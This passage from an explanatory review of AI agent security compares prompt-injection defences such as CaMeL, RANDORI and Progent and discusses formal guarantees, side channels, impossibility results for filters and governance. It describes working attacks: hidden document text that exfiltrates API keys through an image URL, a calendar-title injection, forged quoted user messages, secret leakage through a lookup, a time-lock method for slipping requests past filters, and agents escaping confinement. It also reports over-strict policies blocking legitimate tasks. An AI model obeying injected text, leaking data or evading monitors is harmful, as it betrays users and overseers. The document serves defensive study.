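5. Before sending anything, the interpreter passes the call, its arguments and their labels to a policy function, which returns "allow" or "deny".

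Suppose the policy allows a document to be sent only to people who can already read it. If nobody has tampered with the notes and Bob can already read the document, the interpreter sends it.

Suppose a stranger has edited the notes. If they add an instruction to forward the user's whole mailbox, it has no effect. The reading model has no tools, and the planning model finished the program before anyone opened the notes, so the program contains no step that forwards mail. If the stranger instead replaces Bob's address with another one, the program runs as planned but with the wrong address. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, but the policy function does, because the new address isn't on the document's list of readers. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) also gives an altered recipient as an example of what capabilities block.

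The policy in this example is both too loose and too strict. If the stranger changes the document's name instead, Bob may receive the wrong file, as long as he already had access to it. If Bob has never had access to the document he wants, which is a likely reason for asking for it, the interpreter also blocks the legitimate request, and the user has to approve the message by hand.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

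CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, according to an early figure repeated in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025). *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives the later result as 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, with no successful attacks within CaMeL's threat model. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

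Garby and colleagues explain why two attacks outside the threat model succeeded. In one, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a document, which the attacker had written. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack because the quotation included the attacker's text.

Other groups have found CaMeL just as secure but much less useful. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran it on the full benchmark, and none of 629 attacks succeeded. But CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks without an attack and 195 of 629 with one, while SecureClaw's own system completed 59 without an attack and 356 with one. In Garby and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs. They cite a third group, which saw it complete 7 of 21 tasks in a workplace chat program.

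All three groups compared CaMeL with their own systems, so they had little incentive to get the best performance from it. Still, Garby and colleagues traced much of the loss to CaMeL's policy checks. When they turned the checks off, CaMeL completed 32 runs with one model and 34 with another. A deployment with strict policies may therefore not reach 77%.

Their own agent, RANDORI, keeps the checks on and recovers most of the lost usefulness, partly because it can test its programs before running them for real. An agent that writes programs often has to rewrite them after an error, but the error message may contain text from an untrusted source, which makes the rewritten program untrustworthy. CaMeL censors the messages, which gives no formal guarantee. RANDORI tests its program in a simulated world with trusted contents and runs it in the real one only when it is ready.

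RANDORI's planning model can also *endorse* a value by declaring in the program that this piece of untrusted data may count as trusted. It does this before the agent has read anything from outside. The table shows results on the banking tasks for two of the models tested. The last column counts only attacked runs that finished.

| Agent | Model | Runs completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
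| RANDORI | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| RANDORI | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| RANDORI, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The 48 runs are 16 tasks repeated three times, so the differences in usefulness are uncertain. For RANDORI with GPT-5.2, the 95% confidence interval is 75% plus or minus about 19 percentage points.

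Much of the protection in these tests needs no labels, which is why attacks rarely succeeded even with CaMeL's checks off. Garby and colleagues examined all 144 combinations of task and attack and found that in 97 of them, the attack required a step that would not normally appear in a program written for the user's task, so planning before reading was usually enough to stop it. Planning first failed in two runs of CaMeL without checks, where the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file precisely. The planning model wrote a program that had a branch for each tool and could carry out whatever instruction was in the file, which gave control to whoever had written it.

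In both of RANDORI's failures, a user asked it to follow the payment instructions in a text file after an attacker had replaced the file's contents. Data-flow rules can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one in the same file. They can only block every payment that depends on the file, as RANDORI does without endorsement.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adapts CaMeL to systems where several agents work together, and Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT extends it by checking the whole program before any of it runs.

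### What the guarantee covers

An agent behind a reference monitor can't take an action, or send data along a route, that its security policy forbids. This holds whatever the agent reads and whatever its model tries to do, on three conditions:

- the policy is correct, so that it forbids what the user and the operator would want it to forbid;
- the trusted computing base works, including the operating system, the sandbox, the monitor and any code that assigns or updates labels;
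- every path to a protected file, account or network goes through the monitor.

A bad policy leaves the guarantee intact, but the monitor then protects the wrong things.

The trusted computing base can be larger than it appears. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting an agent's saved memories, lists what its theorems rely on, including the interpreter, the division of tools into sensitive and ordinary ones, and a channel that distinguishes text the user typed from text the user pasted. CaMeL needs a similar distinction because it trusts the user's request, so a stranger's text that the user pastes in goes straight to the planning model. Narisetty and colleagues think real deployments will fail at assigning the first labels correctly. FIDES, another system that tracks labels, treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

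CaMeL also had unchecked paths, and Garby and colleagues found one in how it handles program branches. Suppose a flag starts as true, and a later line changes it to false if the user's secret bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the flag as secret only if that line runs. When the balance is high, the flag stays true and counts as public, even though its value reveals something about the balance. The program can then leak this through whether it sends an email.

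They found a second leak in the loop that restarts a program after an error, which is ordinary Python outside the interpreter. Nothing tracks the information that passes through this loop. Whether the policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, so one restart can reveal one bit, and repeated restarts can reveal the whole secret. Debenedetti and colleagues had already demonstrated other side channels (indirect ways for information to escape) in their own system. Tallam and Miller describe one in which a program repeats a harmless web request a secret number of times, so anyone who counts the requests learns the number.

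Finally, the guarantee covers only the actions a system takes, not the text it writes. A poisoned document can still lead to a misleading summary that the user acts on, even when every monitor works correctly. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) presents PACT, which tracks the source of each argument in a tool call separately. PACT explicitly does not cover harmful text inside a permitted argument, or attacks that make the model choose a dangerous tool but use only trusted values with it.

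### What the proofs assume

Garby and colleagues went further than testing RANDORI. They proved a property called noninterference for every program in the language it runs on, and checked the proof by computer. Take two runs of an agent that differ only in their secrets. Noninterference means that someone who sees only the public outputs can't tell the runs apart. Since language models choose their words partly at random, the theorem compares probabilities. Let μ₀(q) and μ₁(q) be the probabilities that the two runs end with public output *q*. The theorem guarantees that there is a function ω, with values adding up to at most 1, such that for every *q*

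μ₀(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q).

If both runs always finish, each set of probabilities adds up to 1, so ω can't exceed either set and the two must be identical. If a run sometimes hangs, its probabilities add up to less than 1, and the two sets may differ by as much as the shortfall allows. The theorem therefore permits a secret to affect whether the agent finishes. The same result applies to trust, so untrusted inputs can't affect trusted outputs. Endorsement weakens this protection for trust but not for secrecy.

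The developer still has to label the sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools. The theorem also treats every data source as part of the program, which Garby and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

Noninterference is more than most users want, because an agent that no email could influence would be a poor mail assistant. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) therefore compares an agent with a hypothetical twin that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure if it leaks nothing that the twin wouldn't also leak. The paper proves that any plan meets this standard if, on first reading untrusted text, the agent permanently loses every tool that an injection could misuse. The proof covers runs that end, injections that each cause a single tool call, and a model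 that follows them on a schedule fixed in advance. If sending email is one of the lost tools, the assistant could read the overnight mail but couldn't reply to it.

In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) look for a common way to state such claims. Cryptographers define security as a game in which an adversary with stated powers tries to cause a forbidden result, and they call a system secure if no efficient adversary has more than a negligible advantage. In the paper's version, the adversary may be able to inspect the model, plant training data, or plant text that the model reads later. The paper also defines completeness, which requires the system to do its job when nobody is attacking. Without that requirement, an agent that refused everything would count as perfectly secure.

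A result is acceptable if it satisfies a condition φ. This condition can combine several others, such as helpfulness (φ₁) and harmlessness (φ₂) in φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂. Villa and colleagues prove that designers can treat the parts separately and then combine them, but they also say that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for a general-purpose system. People can use the game to compare claims once someone has supplied φ, but supplying φ is much the same problem as writing a correct policy.

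Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, show how much a single assumption can carry. In their design, the agent has to submit each action *j* as structured data, which a fixed program translates into a logical formula ⟦j⟧. A solver then looks for a contradiction in

C = s ∧ ⟦j⟧ ∧ Φ,

where *s* describes the current state of the system and Φ is the list of safety rules. If the solver finds a contradiction, the system blocks the action. The theorem states that a system which starts out safe stays safe after any number of steps.

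The proof goes one step at a time. If the system blocks an action, the state stays safe because nothing changes. If the system allows an action, the solver has shown only that the action's *description* is consistent with the rules. To conclude that the real state is safe, Wu and colleagues assume what they call Structured Intent Fidelity, which requires the real action to match its description and have no side effects that the description leaves out.

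The Claude Code attack described earlier shows how this can fail. The agent leaked secret keys through a command that tests whether another computer responds. The command also looks up the other computer's name, and that lookup carried the keys. A natural description of the command mentions no transfer of data. If it also omitted the lookup, the solver would approve the command under a rule against sending secrets out, and the theorem would not cover the leak.

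Wu and colleagues call their guarantee conditional and describe turning open-ended language into formal logic as an active research problem. They keep the set of possible actions small so that people can check each translation by hand. They tested the system on two scenarios, a series of bank transfers and an attempt to take data from a simulated company. No attack succeeded, the system blocked no legitimate action, and the core check took 0.44 milliseconds. They present the scenarios as illustrations, not as a measure of security.

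### Lost usefulness and label explosion

The reruns of CaMeL are good evidence that strict enforcement can stop an agent from doing much of its work. Much of the problem is what security researchers call label explosion. When text from several sources enters a model, nobody can yet reliably tell which source influenced which part of the output, so the only safe rule is to give the output every label on the input. After a few steps, everything the agent produces may be labeled both untrusted and secret, and the policy will block nearly all of it.

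Finer tracking helps. For example, CaMeL keeps values in separate variables, so an address from the meeting notes doesn't contaminate the rest of the program. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a web agent could label text by the site it came from, or that researchers could measure a source's influence by removing it and seeing how the agent's actions change. The paper describes tracking labels through the model itself as an open problem.

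Controlled exceptions do more for usefulness at present. Garby and colleagues give the example of an agent that sorts incoming mail and puts the category in the subject line of its reply. The category is untrusted because it comes from a stranger's email, so the program endorses it only if it is on a short list. With *n* categories, the attacker can convey at most log₂ n bits, or three bits for a list of eight, and can't insert any text. A payment is harder to secure this way because the amount and the recipient can't come from a short list. RANDORI completed five or six fewer of its 48 runs without endorsement, depending on the model, but the only two successful attacks were ones that endorsement allowed.

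Users can also approve exceptions, as they do in CaMeL when the policy blocks something they want. Narisetty and colleagues warn that this gives the attacker a person to deceive, and that people who see too many requests stop reading them. Tallam and Miller would reserve the strictest checks for actions that outsiders can see or that nobody can undo, such as a bank transfer, and allow low-risk reading after a basic check of the source. This would mean fewer approval requests, but it would still leave the most dangerous decisions to a person who may be in a hurry.

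Some ordinary tasks are difficult for any of these methods because a stranger's text is supposed to cause an action. For example, a user may ask an agent to read an email and add any meeting it requests to the calendar. Narisetty and colleagues say that nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks can be secured, and they call this the deepest open problem in the area.

### Writing policies for vague requests

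A monitor needs exact rules, but users rarely provide them. An instruction such as "do not share sensitive data" leaves open what counts as sensitive, which depends on the situation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that a formal policy translated from such an instruction should permit the same actions as the instruction in every state the system can reach. Nobody can check this directly because the instruction is ambiguous. The paper therefore asks researchers to define the relevant terms for each system, find restricted forms of language that make checking more reliable, and limit how far a translation can stray from the original.

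When the task changes, as in the earlier GitLab example, any untrusted text already in the agent's context could influence the new policy. Christodorescu and colleagues note that clearing the context and starting again is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned.

Existing systems often ask a language model to do the translation. Progent, for example, checks every tool call against exact rules but can let a model write and update those rules. Its developers reported that it cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues tested it on part of the same benchmark with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks the agent completed during attacks also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

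They then attacked the part of Progent that looked weakest. They planted text that presented a malicious action as a routine step the user had already authorised, hoping the policy-writing model would permit it. Only 2.6% of these attacks succeeded, which is mildly encouraging. But the politer wording may also have made the agent less likely to obey, and the team tried only one kind of attack on one weak model. The study is a preprint from a company that builds such tools.

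Developers can instead write the rules themselves for the tools that matter most. This works best when there are few tools. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL needs a policy function for each tool, and that a company with hundreds may end up with rules that conflict or repeat each other.

Rules about single calls also miss some of what people want. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL can check for approval only when the agent tries to disconnect the computer, perhaps after a long and expensive investigation. CaMeLoT turns the agent's program into a map of every order in which its steps could run, and searches the map for a route that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it describes it to the planning model, which tries to repair the program. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT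 sometimes rejects a safe program. CaMeLoT can also use a model to extract requirements from the user's request, but this brings back the translation problem.

Supporters of outside enforcement can fairly reply that a model using its own judgement faces the same vague request, and that nobody can read that judgement in advance. People can read a written policy and correct its mistakes. That is a good reason to have one, but it is far from a guarantee that the agent will do only what the user meant.

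### Agents that defeat their confinement

Critics also expect containment to get harder as models improve, because a capable enough agent will find a flaw in whatever confines it. The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026, described earlier, shows that agents can already find such flaws.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that failures like this show gaps in how people applied the principles, not that containment can't work. The paper asks designers to expect the model itself to attack the trusted computing base. Every interface the agent can reach has to withstand hostile use, just as a kernel has to handle any system call a malicious program makes.

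It also argues that written policies are easier to improve than models. If a developer narrows the set of permitted actions, everything the old policy forbade stays forbidden. Retraining a model to resist one attack, by contrast, may make another easier. But the policy's advantage depends on the monitor working correctly, and the objection is that it may not.

The reply is most convincing when the trusted parts are small enough to examine thoroughly. The paper concedes that containment is hard to build and test when it depends on large, general-purpose services, which many useful agents need. Wu and colleagues already assume a superhuman model that knows every rule and how the solver works, but they also assume it can't alter the solver or bypass the monitor. Garby and colleagues' proofs make errors in their interpreter much less likely, but they don't cover the operating system and network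 underneath it, where a capable agent could also look for a way out.

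## The case that no full defence exists and use must be limited

Training makes a mail assistant harder to hijack, and a monitor can restrict where its messages go, but an attacker who succeeds can still misuse whatever permissions the job requires. Some security engineers conclude that, with present models, designers should assume attacks will sometimes succeed. On this view, an assistant should have no permissions that would be intolerable in an attacker's hands, and should not be used for jobs that require them.

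### Who takes this view

In the December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully mitigated and adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". The post says designers should judge that risk by imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. David C fears that prompt injection will follow the same pattern as SQL injection as companies build generative AI into most of their software. SQL injection came to light in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after a great many websites had come to depend on SQL without protecting themselves. It took a decade of leaks to bring better defaults.

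In *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025), Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, responded to a demonstration by a researcher named Bargury, who hid 300 words of instructions in a document, in white type at size one, and shared it with a victim's Google Drive. When the victim asked ChatGPT to summarise a meeting, it followed the hidden instructions to search the Drive for API keys, which are passwords that programs use, and add them to the web address of an image. Loading the image sent the keys to the attacker. "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks," Schneier wrote.

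In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, published on Schneier on Security in February 2026, Schneier and three co-authors still think nobody can fix prompt injection in current language models. They divide an attack into seven steps, from getting in to doing harm, and advise defenders to assume the first will succeed and block the later ones. In one case they describe, researchers hid an instruction in the title of a calendar invitation. When the victim asked Google's assistant about upcoming meetings, the assistant opened Zoom and streamed video of the victim. An assistant without permission to open Zoom could have read the same invitation and done much less damage.

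OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and it has little reason to exaggerate the problem because it sells agents. It also advised users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible and to avoid broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed".

OpenAI has since put more weight on limiting the damage from successful attacks. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) describes a planted email that reads like an ordinary message about a company restructuring and worked 50% of the time in testing. OpenAI says filters on incoming text usually miss such attacks, because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie, and recommends designing systems so that a successful attack can do only limited harm. But it hasn't concluded that people should stop using agents. It puts "Elevated Risk" labels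 on some features and plans to remove the labels once its safeguards are good enough.

### The missing security assumption

Cryptographers can rarely prove outright that a cipher is secure. They usually prove that breaking it would be at least as hard as some well-known problem, such as finding the two large primes whose product is a given number. Mathematicians have long searched for a fast way to do this without finding one, so people trust ciphers that depend on the problem being hard. Christodorescu and colleagues call the claim that it is hard a security assumption. In computer systems, the corresponding assumption is that attackers can't tamper with the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that enforce the system's security. For example, many processors can mark a region of memory as data and will then never run anything stored there as a program.

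Christodorescu and colleagues say it is unclear what the assumption could be for an AI agent. One candidate is that it is hard to find text that makes the model obey an attacker, but programs such as GCG search for this kind of text and often find it. The assumption would also apply to only one set of weights. Each new model would need a new assumption, which would lack the long record of failed attempts that makes people trust that factoring is hard. CaMeL avoids this problem by basing its guarantee on an interpreter, but the guarantee covers only what the interpreter controls.

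A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would help a great deal, but it wouldn't be a full defence, because any data an agent uses to decide what to do can influence what it does. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a tool description containing doctored usage examples. An agent may follow no instruction in the description and still copy a harmful setting from the examples.

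*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that today's models can't be guaranteed to keep instructions separate from data. The proof covers models that convert both into the same kind of internal numbers, and concludes that no mechanism working only within that process can guarantee which text will control the model. It assumes the weights aren't of the unusual kind that would make a model unresponsive to its input. The proof doesn't rule out partial defences, which the paper recommends.

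### What a filter cannot catch

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models, no fast filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof has four main premises:

- the filter runs significantly faster than the model;
- the filter's designers can query the model, but the filter has no full access to its internals;
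- innocent prompts vary enough for someone to hide a message in them;
- time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve. Its maker multiplies two large primes to get *n* and picks a starting number *r*. To solve it, someone has to square *r*, keep the remainder after dividing by *n*, and repeat this *t* times, which gives

r^(2^t) mod n.

Suppose n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. Squaring r ten times modulo 77 gives 16. The maker knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent, 2^10 = 1,024, with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2^4 = 16. The proof assumes that, with large primes, nobody without the factors can speed up the squaring, even by using many computers at once.

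The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. A program that generates text normally uses random numbers to choose among likely words. The attacker feeds the program the puzzle and the encrypted request in place of those numbers. Both look random, so the result reads like an innocent prompt. The target model recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't detect the request.

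No ordinary model is known to decode prompts in this way. Ball and colleagues built theirs for the proof and concede that its behaviour may look contrived. They reply that flaws that look artificial can matter, and cite one in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, that a thief used in 2016 to steal over $60 million. The theorem doesn't show that filters fail on the models people use, or that a monitor reading a model's internal activations would fail. It concerns harmful requests in general, not emails from third parties. It also doesn't apply to fixed limits on actions, since software can refuse to send mail without determining whether the prompt was an attack. Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on a model's output, but only for cases where it is hard to judge whether the output is harmful.

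*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) considers software that rewrites prompts before the model sees them. If the software leaves every safe prompt unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites, it must also leave unchanged a prompt on the boundary between safe and unsafe, because there are safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. Under further conditions, some unsafe prompts just past the boundary get through too. The theorem does not apply to a defence that alters some harmless prompts or treats two similar prompts very differently, as a filter does when it accepts one and rejects the other.

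A simpler argument applies directly to prompt injection. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The approval may be real, or an attacker may have made it up. If the agent can't check, its input is the same in both cases, so it pays with the same probability *p*. It wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − *p* and falls for the attack with probability *p*. These two error rates add up to 1, so an agent that falls for only 1% of such attacks also refuses 99% of the honest requests that look the same.

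The theorem doesn't show how often an agent will face a pair like this. An agent that can look up the approval in the department's records can tell the two emails apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect the problem to become more common as agents work with less supervision, because each check covers only some of the claims an attacker could make.

Their experiments suggest that such claims work. They had a model write emails to an assistant whose user hadn't authorised it to send anything, and rewrite each one up to 15 times. The assistant, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, sent a message in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Most often, the attacking model forged an earlier message from the user and quoted it in the thread. Software could catch this forgery by checking the user's sent mail. A filter that reads only the incoming email has much less information, and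 two filters made by Meta did little better than chance at detecting emails that falsely claimed authority.

### Two rules for limiting the damage

In June 2025, Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data from an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, find the private data and send it to the attacker. Willison advises avoiding the combination, a defence that doesn't depend on detecting the attack.

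Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published that October, extends this to other kinds of damage. In a single session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three properties and can't be split into separate sessions, the agent should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Willison's and Meta's rules differ for an assistant that reads strangers' mail and can delete files but can't send anything. It doesn't meet Willison's condition because it can't leak data, but it has all three of Meta's properties because deleting files counts as changing state.

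The mail assistant from the earlier example reads the overnight mail, searches the whole mailbox and sends replies, so it fails both tests. There are three ways to change that.

The assistant's owner could remove the untrusted content by letting the assistant read only mail from approved senders, so that strangers could no longer reach it directly. But a colleague might forward a stranger's message, so the software would also have to exclude forwarded text. An attacker might also break into an approved account, so the owner would have to trust that those accounts were secure. The assistant would then be useful mainly for internal mail.

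The owner could instead take away the private data. The assistant would see one message at a time and a public price list, but not the rest of the mailbox. A stranger could no longer use it to steal bank statements. The assistant could still tell customers the shop's opening hours, but it couldn't check what a customer had agreed the week before. A stranger could still make it send an embarrassing reply in the owner's name. Both rules allow this, so satisfying them doesn't make an agent safe in every respect.

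Removing the assistant's ability to send data out would keep the most useful features. The assistant could read everything and write drafts, but the owner would have to send them. It could no longer answer mail overnight, and a tired owner might send a draft that contained something it shouldn't. A poisoned message could still distort a summary. The owner would also have to block less obvious routes, such as loading an image, which Bargury's attack used to send data out. In August 2026, Willison agreed with the security researcher Johann Rehberger that the only safe way to run coding agents that may attract attackers is in a sandbox with restricted network access and no passwords or keys inside.

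OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) introduced a version of this. In Lockdown Mode, the browser shows only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The mode also limits or turns off image support in responses, file downloads, live connections to other services, and ChatGPT's long research and agent features. OpenAI made it available to personal accounts in June 2026, but says most users don't need it.

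*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a design in which an assistant loses its dangerous tools once it reads a stranger's text. Starting a new session can safely restore them only if nothing the stranger wrote carries over. Schneier and Barath Raghavan, quoted in Willison (2025), point out that even a summary of the old conversation may contain the injection, while deleting everything loses useful context.

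### Whether the remaining risk is acceptable

People already rely on much software that nobody has proved safe. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data* recommends treating prompt injection like buffer overflows, a common programming error that lets attackers run their own code. Companies assume that some overflows will occur, use several layers of defence and limit what a break-in can reach. However, a programmer who finds a buffer overflow can usually fix it completely, while training a model to resist one attack doesn't guarantee that it will resist a reworded version.

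OpenAI compares agents to human workers. A customer-service worker who can give refunds will sometimes fall for a lie, so employers limit the refunds and accept some losses. This is a good argument for capping what an agent can do, but it understates how easily attackers can reuse a trick on AI agents. A swindler has to fool each worker separately, while a trick that fools one agent could work on many others because companies may use the same model. Tricks can also carry over between different models. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took the emails that worked best against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and tried them unchanged on other models. The emails worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

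Businesses can also put a price on some of the risk. Suppose a shop's assistant can refund at most £50 per customer, and 1,000 dishonest customers try to trick it in a year. If 2% succeed, the shop loses at most £1,000, which may be far less than it saves in wages. The shop can estimate this easily because it has capped each loss and bears it itself. The harm from leaked medical records is much harder to price because it has no natural cap, patients suffer much of it, and one attack that works on every copy of the assistant could cause many leaks at once.

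A falling success rate makes this sum look better, and OpenAI argues that better defences also raise the cost of attacking. Someone who sends the same trick to a million inboxes may give up if it hardly ever works. A low success rate helps less against a patient attacker who can practise on their own account and send the victim only the version that worked. It also helps less if people give agents more access because they are safer. If attacks succeed a tenth as often but each one does ten times the damage, the expected loss is the same.

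## Whether hacking is a problem for engineers or for rule-makers

A shop has good reason to protect its refund assistant because it bears the losses, but a clinic has less reason to protect medical records because patients suffer most of the harm from a leak. Some people conclude from cases like the clinic's that AI security is mainly a job for legislators, regulators and company boards. Others think it is mainly for engineers, since no law can make a defence work.

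### The case for engineering

A court may hold a company to its promise not to misuse customers' mail, but that promise doesn't bind a stranger who sends the company's AI assistant a malicious email. Laws against hacking apply to the stranger, but police often can't identify the sender or have no authority in the country the email came from. Whether the attack works depends on how the system handles the message.

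Good intentions don't change that. Anthropic clearly wanted to protect the keys that leaked through Claude Code in the attack described earlier, and a company that cared nothing for its users would have had the same flaw if it had made the same mistake.

Outsiders can also check a security claim without trusting whoever makes it. In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a new standard cipher. It published the fifteen designs it accepted, and experts spent about two years trying to break them. NIST then chose a cipher by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which the US government now uses to protect its own secrets. The government didn't have to vouch for either man, because so many people had tried to break the design and failed.

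Some claims about AI allow the same kind of check. Anyone can rerun the computer-checked proof behind RANDORI, and Chen and colleagues made their own measurements of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 instead of relying on Google or OpenAI. Researchers can buy access to a model, but they need the owner's permission to test whether a data centre keeps its model weights safe, because breaking in without permission is a crime. If the owner refuses, only a law can give them access.

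### Outside control and the owner's conduct

Whether someone else could take control of an AI system is a separate question from what its owner will do with it. Suppose a government runs an agent that reads citizens' messages and lists its critics. Engineers could prevent any outsider from reading or altering the list. The agent would then be secure, but the government would still use it to persecute people, because a reference monitor enforces whatever rules the owner writes. Conversely, a charity with good aims may run an agent that any stranger can hijack.

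A regulator therefore cannot treat a company's good behavior as evidence that outsiders can't break in, or a successful security test as evidence about the company's plans. People who argue about "AI safety" in general often confuse the two issues.

The engineering and rule-making problems affect each other when someone steals a model's weights. The thief never agreed to the developer's rules and can retrain the model to drop its refusals. A developer's promises about how people may use its model protect the public only while the developer controls every copy. So even people who worry mainly about how AI companies behave have reason to care about security, though it won't make those companies act responsibly.

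### Who pays for a breach

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, made the best-known argument for governance in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He wrote that "information insecurity is at least as much due to perverse incentives" as to technical failings. One example is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and suffered waves of fraud. American banks spent less on security and had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

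A little arithmetic shows how strong this effect can be. It is a simplified version of a model that the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002, with invented numbers. Suppose a breach would do £100 million of damage, and a company that spends nothing on defence has a 10% chance of one each year. Spending *z* million pounds lowers that chance to 0.1/(1 + z), so the first million halves it. If the company bears a share *s* of the damage, its expected yearly cost in millions is

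z + 10s/(1 + z),

which is lowest when z = √(10s) − 1.

A company that bears all the damage spends £2.16 million on defences and reduces the risk to 3.2%. One that bears a fifth of the damage spends about £0.41 million, which leaves the risk at 7.1%, and one that bears a tenth spends nothing. All three could buy the same defences against the same attackers. Better technology would help the third company's customers only if it became very cheap or if someone made the company use it.

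Competition adds to the problem. Anderson pointed out that in markets where customers prefer the most popular product, a company does well to release early and fix security later. Buyers rarely punish this because they can't see how secure a product is. An agent built like CaMeL refuses some tasks that a less protected rival completes, and buyers notice the refusals but may never learn that the rival leaks data.

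Even the company that bears all the damage accepts a 3.2% risk, since reducing it further would cost more than it saved. Whether that is low enough depends on what is at stake and who might attack. Stopping amateurs costs far less than stopping a foreign intelligence service. Engineers can estimate both costs, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk patients or the public should bear.

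Responsibility is also divided among several parties. The Frontier Model Forum assigns parts of it to model developers, businesses that deploy agents, tool makers, the sites that agents visit and users. It sensibly says that guidance should match what each party controls. But each can assume that another has dealt with a given attack, unless a contract or law specifies who must.

Employees are a further difficulty, because someone with permission to copy the weights can take a bribe or fall for a lie even if the software has no flaws. According to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026), US senators asked the heads of nine companies in April 2026 how they vet and monitor staff with privileged access, and how many Chinese nationals can reach the weights. The senators also asked whether the companies have policies for telling the government about threats they detect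 (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Engineers can require two people to approve any copying of the weights, which makes a single bribe less useful. But they can't settle by technical tests whether to restrict jobs by nationality, because that also involves fairness and foreign policy as well as security.

### The view that known controls would be enough

Some security professionals think that securing AI systems requires no new science and little new law, provided people use what they already have. Johnson (2026) quotes several of them in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, says companies can monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect unusual behaviour. He accepts that this will reduce capability and speed somewhat, and calls that "a familiar cybersecurity challenge".

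Hartman and the others were discussing agents that break out of tests and attack other people's systems, so their argument applies only partly to outside hackers. Restricting permissions also limits what an agent can do after a stranger hijacks it, but this helps less with the mail assistant, which needs broad permissions for its ordinary work. The Frontier Model Forum takes a middle position, saying that established standards such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework still apply to the infrastructure around an agent, but that agents also bring problems those frameworks weren't designed to address.

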